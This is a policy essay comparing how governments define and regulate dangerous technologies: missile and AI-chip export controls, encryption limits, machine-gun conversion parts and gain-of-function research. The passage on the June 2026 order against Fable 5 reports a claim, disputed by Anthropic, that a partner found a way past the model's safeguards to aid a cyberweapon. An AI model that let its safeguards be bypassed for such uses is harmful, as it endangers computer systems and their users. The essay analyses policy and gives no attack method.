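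A seller could avoid these controls by keeping a product just under the performance limit, or by selling parts too ordinary to list. Many governments therefore add a catch-all, which requires a licence for unlisted goods intended for a suspect end use. This adds a purpose test, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, to a list based on measurements. The Wisconsin Project's *India's Missiles and Rockets* describes the American version, under which a firm needs a licence if it "knows or is informed" that its products will help to develop certain Indian missiles and space rockets.

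An export control restricts who can receive an item, while a ban prohibits the item itself. The United States, for example, helped write the missile list and has hundreds of long-range missiles of its own. An export control can succeed even if the item becomes more common, as long as the wrong buyers don't get it.

Four groups of countries coordinate most of these lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, covers nuclear material and equipment and generally requires the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards. The Australia Group, which first met in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 announced in 1987, covers missiles, drones and the technology for making them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers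 conventional arms and many dual-use goods, including computers and encryption. None of the four is a treaty, so each member applies the shared list through its own laws.

### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

American officials worked out the payload and range limits for missiles in 1983. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes an account by Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that a new nuclear state's lightest warhead would probably weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms, and the officials settled on a payload of 500. They based the 300-kilometre range on Korea, the most compact region where they expected nuclear missiles to spread. An army there would want to keep its launchers well back from the border and still hit targets deep on the other side.

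The payload limit was based on the weight of a crude nuclear bomb and soon proved too narrow. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads, which can be much lighter. In 1992 and 1993, the members added missiles with a range of 300 kilometres to the list, whatever their payload, under looser rules. They also agreed to refuse by default to export any missile they judged was meant to carry weapons of mass destruction (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*).

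A missile can fly further with a lighter payload. China argued that its M-11 missile fell outside the limits because it carried 800 kilograms for only 280 kilometres. The United States replied that the same missile could carry 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, and China accepted that way of measuring in 1994. Under the current list, governments are to take this trade-off into account. The list also defines range as the furthest a fully fuelled rocket could fly, so a seller can't avoid the limit by promising that the buyer will only use it for short flights.

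Space launchers are harder to control because their technology is "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, according to the MTCR's summary of its rules. The guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but few orbital rockets could meet that condition. The MTCR therefore lists launchers with ballistic missiles in Category I. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports in this category, whatever the buyer's purpose, and never to export factories for making these items.

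In the 1960s, NASA sent India unclassified technical reports on the Scout, a small American satellite launcher. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India's Missiles*, India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, had a virtually identical design and could put only 40 kilograms into orbit. India later used the SLV-3's first stage as the first stage of the Agni, a missile first tested in 1989 and built to carry a tonne for at least 1,200 kilometres.

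Spector credits diplomacy based on the MTCR's standards with helping to end several programmes, including the Condor II missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. Some benign projects also ended. Taiwan abandoned a satellite launcher in 1990, and South Africa abandoned one in 1994 along with a closely related missile. Spector also lists China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but American intelligence concluded by 1999 that Pakistan had them. He acknowledges that changes of government and the end of the Cold War helped in nearly all the successful cases.

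The regime did much less to stop countries determined to build missiles themselves. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea all expanded their missile forces while outside it. NTI's *India Missile Overview* judges that four decades of domestic investment, which India needed because it was not a member, left its missile industry nearly invulnerable to export controls. India joined in 2016 without having to give up its missiles. The number of possible suppliers is also growing. SIPRI's *Mapping the Spread of NewSpace Companies* (2024) examined 49 countries outside the regime and found that just over a third had adopted the regime's control list in their export laws.

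A large surveillance drone can exceed both of the MTCR's Category I thresholds without posing much of a nuclear threat. In the New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, called the MTCR "gravely out of date" for many drones. In 2020 the United States stopped treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category I, and in September 2025 it began reviewing some drones for export as if they were fighter aircraft. CSIS argues that American restraint simply created other suppliers, noting that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in 2022. But Turkey is also an MTCR member, and it found a large market for its Bayraktar TB2, which carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the payload threshold.

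### Encryption and the 40-bit key

A performance limit on rockets at least applies to a physical object that someone has to build and ship. In the 1990s the United States tried to apply a performance limit to software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition because US intelligence agencies did not want foreigners using codes the agencies could not break.

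Export controls on encryption software limited the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, companies could fairly easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A 56-bit key allows 65,536 times as many. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

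Researchers and students could soon break the encryption that companies were allowed to export under this limit. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same rate a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

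Strong encryption was leaving the country despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Supporters later exported a newer version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

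The distinction between paper and disk also led to a lawsuit. In 1994 the State Department decided that the textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported freely but that a floppy disk containing the code printed in it could not. Philip Karn, the engineer who had requested the decision, sued and lost in the district court. In a separate case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

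By then the government had largely given up controlling encryption exports. At the end of 1996 it had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most foreign buyers after a single technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government. The courts had put pressure on the government to loosen the controls, but no final judgment struck them down.

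The ease of copying software was enough by itself to defeat export controls as a way of keeping strong encryption from determined foreigners. PGP was available worldwide nearly nine years before the rules changed, and anyone with its code and a computer had the finished product. A missile design is also information, but the missile still has to be built. India had the reports on the Scout rocket in the 1960s but did not launch a satellite until 1980, because it had to make the motors.

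Copying defeated the controls in practice, but the government gave in only when commercial demand made them too expensive to keep. The controls survived the release of PGP because few people used it, and for most of the 1990s they kept strong encryption out of mass-market American products sold abroad. With the growth of online shopping and banking, American companies faced large losses to foreign competitors. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many web servers would still accept weak export-grade keys, which let attackers break supposedly secure connections.

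The Missile Technology Control Regime avoids the worst of this problem by exempting technology in the public domain and software on general sale from its control list.

### AI chips

Chips are closer to rockets than to software, because very few companies can build the factories needed to make the best ones. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The first rule covered chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 for processing. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

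The controls covered only chips that reached both figures, so Nvidia, the leading maker, could avoid them by reducing one. It slowed the data links on two of its chips and left their processing speed unchanged.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Licence required from 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, licence required from 2023 |
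| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence required from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, licence required from 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Allowed in 2023, licence required from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences possible case by case from January 2026 |

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the link speed from the test. It kept 4,800 as the main limit and put many chips scoring 2,400 or more under lighter controls. It also limited processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from evading the rule by selling many small chips instead of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing score, but its fast memory made it better at running a trained AI model than that figure implies.

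The next changes were political as well as technical. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, which scored 2,370, needed a licence too, and sales stopped. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, while Chinese officials were discouraging their own companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which scored nearly seven times as much as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. A rule of January 2026 opened case-by-case review to chips scoring below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory speed and a cap on volume. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still too powerful to qualify.

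Smuggling has weakened the controls, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because the rules have not generally treated remote use as an export.

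The controls have not kept China from building strong AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the first limit. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* listed DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models but described three American companies as clearly ahead. That lead is consistent with the controls slowing Chinese developers, but money and talent could also explain it, and repeated changes to the limit make the controls' effect harder to isolate.

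### The June 2026 order against two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for the company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, and the order became, in effect, a temporary ban.

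The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

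The order named two products and set no performance limit. According to reports that Rozenshtein cites, the government did not plan to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government was supposed to be setting thresholds for the most capable models under an executive order of 2 June, but Forecast International judged in *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) that it had almost certainly not finished. The government also had no working list entry to rely on. The Biden administration had created one for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

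Commerce instead informed the company by letter that it now needed a licence, using the "is informed" part of the catch-all. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a model counts as exporting it, since users receive only answers to their questions while the weights stay on the company's servers. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but existing rules do not treat ordinary program files as released technology merely because someone might, with much effort, work out the source code from them.

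Anthropic could obey the order because it still controlled the servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights. The government would then face the same problem it had with PGP, although it could still try to control the expensive chips needed to run a large model.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, under the letter that ended the controls, Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies had no published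 standard to follow.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. The executive order of 2 June had explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agree about regulation, both concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such releases in August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

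## Machine gun bans and the parts that convert legal firearms

Unlike export controls on rockets and chips, which depend on measured performance, American law defines a machine gun by how its mechanism works. It therefore restricts a slow machine gun but permits a rifle that someone can fire almost as fast. The rule dates from 1934 and has left hundreds of millions of other guns legal. Since then, some companies have designed accessories that fall just outside the definition, and criminals have used cheap parts to illegally convert legal guns into machine guns.

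### One function of the trigger

A semi-automatic gun loads the next round by itself but fires only once each time the shooter pulls the trigger. Most modern pistols and many rifles work this way. The U.S. Code defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading.

An early draft of the 1934 law would have covered any automatic or semi-automatic gun that could fire 12 or more shots without reloading. Karl Frederick, the president of the National Rifle Association (NRA), told Congress that the test should be what a gun does with a single function of the trigger, and Congress adopted wording close to his.

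The National Firearms Act of 1934 restricted machine guns without banning them. It required owners to register them and put a $200 tax on each transfer, about what a Thompson submachine gun then cost and close to $5,000 in today's money. In 1968 Congress extended the definition of a machine gun to sets of parts for converting another gun into one, and in 1986 it added single parts made only for that purpose. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives includes both in its *National Firearms Act Definitions*. A conversion part is therefore legally a machine gun even if it isn't installed. This law treats the part and the finished gun alike, whereas many laws control precursors more loosely than the finished item.

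The 1986 law also closed the registry to new civilian machine guns. Civilians may still own machine guns that were lawfully registered before 19 May 1986 and sell them to one another with federal approval. Roughly 176,000 of these guns exist. Because nobody can add to the supply, many sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

Registered machine guns almost never turn up in crime. Accounts of murders with one since 1934 usually cite only two or three, the best known committed by a police officer in Dayton, Ohio, in 1988. This record is weak evidence for the 1986 ban because criminals hardly ever used registered machine guns before it either, as ATF's director told Congress in 1984. Registration and background checks are probably the main reason for such rare use, since they limited ownership to people willing to give the government their names and fingerprints.

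In October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing the 1934 system's registration requirements for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and certain other guns, according to *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* (Williams, 2026). The 1986 ban on new machine guns is a separate law.

### Bump stocks and the Supreme Court

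A bump stock is a rifle accessory that uses recoil to bump the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's stationary finger (Welty, *Supreme Court*, 2024). The rifle can fire hundreds of rounds a minute, but the trigger still moves once for every shot. For years ATF told manufacturers that this kept bump stocks outside the definition of a machine gun, and shops sold them openly.

In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks fired more than 1,000 rounds at a concert crowd in Las Vegas and killed 60 people. ATF then reversed its position and issued a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns. From March 2019 owners had to destroy them or hand them in. ATF estimated that Americans had bought as many as 520,000. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun shop owner, surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued, arguing that ATF had no authority to change what the law covered (Justia, *Garland v. Cargill*,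 2024).

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a bump stock does not make a rifle into a machine gun any more than "a shooter with a lightning-fast trigger finger does" (quoted in The Trace, 2024). He based this on the gun's internal mechanism, in which the trigger has to reset between shots, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter must keep pushing the gun forward as well as pull the trigger.

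In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor focused on the shooter's actions. With a bump stock, the shooter pulls the trigger once, and the rifle keeps firing as long as they hold their finger still and maintain forward pressure. Sotomayor argued that people in 1934 understood a "single function of the trigger" to mean a single pull, and that the majority had set aside the statute's "ordinary meaning both at the time of enactment and today", as quoted in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Garland v. Cargill*.

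The majority had the better argument about the statute's wording, which refers to the trigger and not the finger. ATF's earlier letters also made it hard for the government to argue that the text plainly covered bump stocks. But the dissent was more persuasive about the law's purpose, since Congress was worried about guns that fire rapidly with little effort. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, accepted that the Las Vegas shooting had strengthened the case for treating bump stocks like machine guns, and pointed out that Congress could amend the law. Four days after the ruling, a Republican senator blocked an attempt to pass a bill that would have done so.

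Congress could ban devices according to how fast they let a gun fire, but it would then have to decide how fast is too fast. Some people can fire an ordinary semi-automatic rifle very quickly, and target shooters buy lighter triggers partly for speed. A test based on the mechanism doesn't require a speed limit, but designers then know exactly what they have to avoid.

### Forced-reset triggers

A forced-reset trigger replaces the trigger of an AR-15-style rifle and mechanically returns to its starting position after each shot. The government argued for years that these devices were illegal because constant finger pressure keeps the rifle firing much like an automatic. In 2023 a federal judge in New York thought the government would probably win that argument, but in July 2024 a federal judge in Texas applied *Cargill* and ruled that forced-reset triggers were not machine guns.

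The Trump administration settled the cases in May 2025, before an appeals court resolved the disagreement. The government agreed to allow sales and return the devices it had seized, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department deal ends a ban on an aftermarket trigger* (2025). The manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers, agreed to enforce its patents against copies that could threaten public safety and not to design versions for pistols, as the Justice Department announced in *Department of Justice Announces Settlement of Litigation* (2025). Attorney General Pam Bondi said the deal would "enhance public safety". Giffords, a gun control group, said the administration had "effectively legalized machine guns", as quoted by Sentinel Colorado.

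The condition about pistols has no basis in the statute, which treats pistols and rifles alike. If a forced-reset trigger is not a machine gun, federal machine gun law does not prevent other companies from making one for a pistol, so the settlement relies partly on Rare Breed to stop them by enforcing its patents.

Some states prohibit forced-reset triggers. California bans "multiburst trigger activators", which include certain devices that increase a semi-automatic gun's rate of fire. In June 2025 the California Attorney General's office told police in a bulletin, described in *Attorney General Bonta* (2025), that forced-reset triggers remained illegal in the state. The office announced in April 2026 that ATF had agreed, after California and other states sued, not to return seized triggers to states that prohibit them. The same trigger can be legal under federal law and illegal in California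 because the federal test is based on how the trigger works, while California's is based on its effect on the rate of fire.

### Conversion devices

Congress could change the federal definition of a machine gun to cover bump stocks and forced-reset triggers, which have fallen outside it. That would not help with the small devices, often called switches, that make a semi-automatic pistol fire automatically, because they are already illegal on any reading of the law. Switches have no other purpose, and possessing one without authorisation can bring up to 10 years in prison. But they are cheap and easy to hide, and ATF has found people making conversion devices at home on 3D printers.

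ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts the suspected conversion devices that police recovered in crimes and submitted for tracing:

| Year | Conversion devices recovered and traced |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 658 |
| 2020 | 148 |
| 2021 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | 5,816 |

The total rose by 784 per cent in four years and almost doubled in the last year. ATF attributes the rise both to more devices and to police officers getting better at recognising them, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed. The drop in 2020 also suggests that reporting was uneven. Many police forces probably recovered devices they never submitted, so the true number is likely to be higher.

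The figures include devices for rifles as well as pistols, and they measure the number of devices rather than shootings, so a single arrest can add dozens. In August 2026, for example, ATF seized more than 80 from one suspect in Charlotte, North Carolina (ATF, 2026).

Conversion devices are still a small part of American gun crime. The number of devices equalled about 1.1 per cent of the 515,121 requests ATF received to trace crime guns in 2023. In Minnesota, 88 of the 5,206 guns traced that year, or 1.7 per cent, were machine guns or had been converted into them, according to CBS News' *ATF now tracking machine gun conversion devices recovered at crime scenes*. But someone with a converted pistol can shoot many people very quickly. A 2022 shooting near the California State Capitol that involved a converted pistol killed six people and wounded a dozen.

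The government does enforce this law. The Justice Department set up a task force on conversion devices in September 2024, ATF has trained local police to recognise them, and prosecutors have won prison sentences in cases where agents found them. But officers usually discover a device only after somebody has been arrested or has fired the gun, and by then the law has failed to keep it out of circulation.

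The 1986 ban therefore has a mixed record. Registered machine guns stay out of crime, but anyone willing to break the law can get a similar weapon by adding a small part to a common pistol. Closing the registry restricted the supply of factory-made machine guns but did little to limit the supply of convertible pistols.

### Regulating the pistol

Because police have trouble finding the part that converts a pistol into a machine gun, some states have begun to regulate the pistols it fits. The same reasoning could apply to any legal product that a cheap addition turns into a banned one, possibly including an AI model that can act autonomously once someone adds the right software.

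California passed the first of these laws, AB 1127, in October 2025. Since 1 July 2026 it has barred dealers from selling semi-automatic pistols that can easily be converted into machine guns. The law identifies these pistols by the shape of a part in the trigger mechanism. According to the Firearms Policy Coalition (2026), a gun-rights group challenging the law, this definition covers nearly every Glock on the market and many similar pistols. The Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel (2026), who wrote the bill, describes the law as a way to encourage manufacturers to change their designs, and says that New York, Connecticut and Maryland have passed similar laws.

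One practical advantage of this approach is that a state can inspect a few large manufacturers and licensed dealers much more easily than it can search for thousands of hidden devices. Soon after California's governor signed the law, Glock announced a new series of pistols that gun publications reported would be harder to convert. However, the law does not address the millions of convertible pistols that people already own, and a new design protects the public only until somebody works out how to convert it.

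Opponents object that the law restricts a legal product because of what criminals do to it. Converted pistols were already illegal, and most people who buy a Glock never convert it. *Sacramento Dems Push Glock Ban Amid Criminal Release Controversy* (Parker, 2026) reports critics' complaint that California is punishing law-abiding citizens. Opponents also object on constitutional grounds, because the Supreme Court protects handguns in common use for self-defence. *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) quotes the Justice Department as saying that California has banned "the most popular handgun in America".

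The NRA and two other gun-rights groups sued California within days of the signing. They and the state agreed to end that case in April 2026, according to the Firearms Policy Coalition's *Jaymes v. Bonta*. But the groups are also plaintiffs in another suit, in which they asked for an injunction in August. The federal government sued separately on the day the sales ban took effect. It relied on a statute about patterns of misconduct by law enforcement officers, which the Justice Department had not traditionally used to defend gun rights.

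On 9 July Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to block the California law immediately. She accepted that the claim about access to Glocks might have merit, but found the government's legal theory uncertain and doubted that the law would cause irreparable harm. In her order, quoted in Edwards (2026), *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, she noted that people could keep their pistols, buy them from private sellers through a dealer, and buy stock that dealers had received before 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State Of California* (2026) lists a hearing on 8 September for the government's next request for an injunction and California's motion to dismiss.

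An exemption for older pistols counted against Connecticut's law. Judge Kari Dooley temporarily blocked the law on 30 September in a case brought by Glock and the gun industry's trade association. Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, quotes her as saying the state had not explained why a pistol made that day needed no regulation but "the same firearm manufactured 24 hours later" did. She concluded that the law was probably unconstitutional because Connecticut had not shown that it fitted the country's history of gun regulation, as the Supreme Court requires.

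Exempting existing pistols makes such a law easier to pass and less burdensome for owners, but weakens the claim that the design is too dangerous to sell. Connecticut's attorney general said the state would continue to defend its law. New York faces a similar challenge, filed in August (Edwards, 2026, *New Lawsuit Filed Against New York's Glock Ban*).

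## Defining dangerous research on pathogens

Police can take a pistol apart to check for a conversion device, but a dangerous virus may not exist until an experiment produces it. A rule on such experiments therefore has to rely on predictions, much as a limit on training AI models might depend on forecasts of what they could do. The United States has tried to write a rule for pathogen research several times since 2014.

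The ban on biological weapons is little help in defining dangerous research because it allows work for peaceful purposes, and most of the scientists involved study vaccines, outbreaks or basic biology. The worry is that a pathogen will escape from their laboratories or that somebody else will misuse what they publish.

### What gain of function means

The disputed work is usually called gain-of-function research. In answers to scientists' questions, the U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". That definition covers engineering bacteria to make human insulin and adapting flu strains to grow well in eggs for vaccine production. Gains of function also happen constantly in nature, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) points out.

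A ban on all gain-of-function research, in the literal sense of the term, would stop much ordinary biology, so regulators have always targeted a narrower class of experiments. They have to decide which pathogens and which changes to cover, and how likely a change must be before the rule applies.

Scientists sometimes have a reason to make a pathogen more dangerous. If an experiment shows that an animal virus could evolve to spread among people, governments know to watch for it and can start work on a vaccine.

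### The ferret influenza studies

The modern dispute began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had supported both teams.

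In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, though six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers appeared that year. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of H5N1 work for about a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

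The viruses already existed by the time the board considered the papers. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to look for such research earlier, by checking the projects they funded. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result.

### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014 a series of accidents at government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, led the White House to go further. In October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals by the respiratory route. MERS and SARS are coronavirus diseases that have each killed hundreds of people. The pause covered all influenza viruses, including mild strains. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or tests of natural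 viruses, unless the tests were expected to make the viruses more dangerous.

The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the pause as applying to projects whose "intent" was to enhance a virus. The pause's actual wording was broader, giving more weight to what other scientists would expect an experiment to produce than to the researcher's aim. It could cover an experiment meant only to show how a virus enters cells, if colleagues could see that it would probably produce a more transmissible virus.

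NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists running them to assess whether the pause applied. Seven received exemptions, which agency heads could grant for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later gave higher figures of 21 projects and 10 exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. On either count, more than a third of the projects were exempted. The government had hoped to finish its review in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three.

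### The 2017 framework

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for deciding what to fund. The framework replaced the three named viruses with a general category, the potential pandemic pathogen, which is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Such a pathogen is "enhanced" if it results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Funding agencies had to refer a project to an HHS review group if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

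The 2017 framework covered more kinds of pathogen than the 2014 pause but required a much more dangerous result. Making a mild flu strain slightly more transmissible in mammals could fall under the 2014 wording, but it would meet the 2017 test only if the new strain was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

By early 2023 the review group had considered only three projects, including further work by both laboratories behind the ferret studies. It approved that work. So few reviews could mean that very dangerous proposals are rare, or that agencies were not referring them. GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal.

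The federal biosecurity advisers also warned in 2023 that officials could overlook risky work if a pathogen had to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent to qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. A virus that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions if it spreads widely.

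### A disputed coronavirus grant

From 2014, NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016, EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had made hybrid viruses, and it proposed to make and test more. NIH staff flagged the plan and a committee considered whether it fell under the pause, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of this research.

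NIH decided that the pause did not apply, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous than the viruses they came from. But it required the researchers to stop and report it if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

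Anthony Fauci headed the NIH institute that paid for research in Wuhan, and Senator Rand Paul accused him of funding gain-of-function research there. Fauci denied it, but the two men were using different definitions. In 2024 another senior NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but not the kind the rules covered.

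NIH's condition was a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, since anyone can measure how well a virus grows. But a limit based on measured growth takes effect only after the virus exists, and it works only if the laboratory reports the measurement.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy with two categories. The first covered research on listed pathogens and toxins that could produce any of nine worrying results, and called for review by the scientist's institution and the funder. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not they were on a list, and added review by a government department. The policy dropped the requirement that a pathogen be "highly" virulent. It also defined a result as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, which excluded results that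 were possible but very unlikely.

Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Two days later, NIH abandoned its plans to carry out the policy.

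The order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research". To qualify, research had to enhance the harmfulness or transmissibility of an infectious agent or toxin, be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", and "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes, such as drug resistance, a wider range of hosts or the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. The seven outcomes are close to those in the 2012 policy, which applied to 15 pathogens and toxins and led to a review. The 2025 order applied to any pathogen and directed agencies to suspend funding.

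"Seek or achieve" also did not cover work merely because scientists should have expected it to produce a dangerous result. If they were not seeking that result, nobody could know that the order applied until they had achieved it.

NIH suspended more than 40 awards in 2025, and its deputy director listed another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. But researchers often study how the bacteria become resistant to drugs, and drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes. The American Society for Microbiology objected in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions had stopped research long recognised as essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

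### What is in force in late 2026

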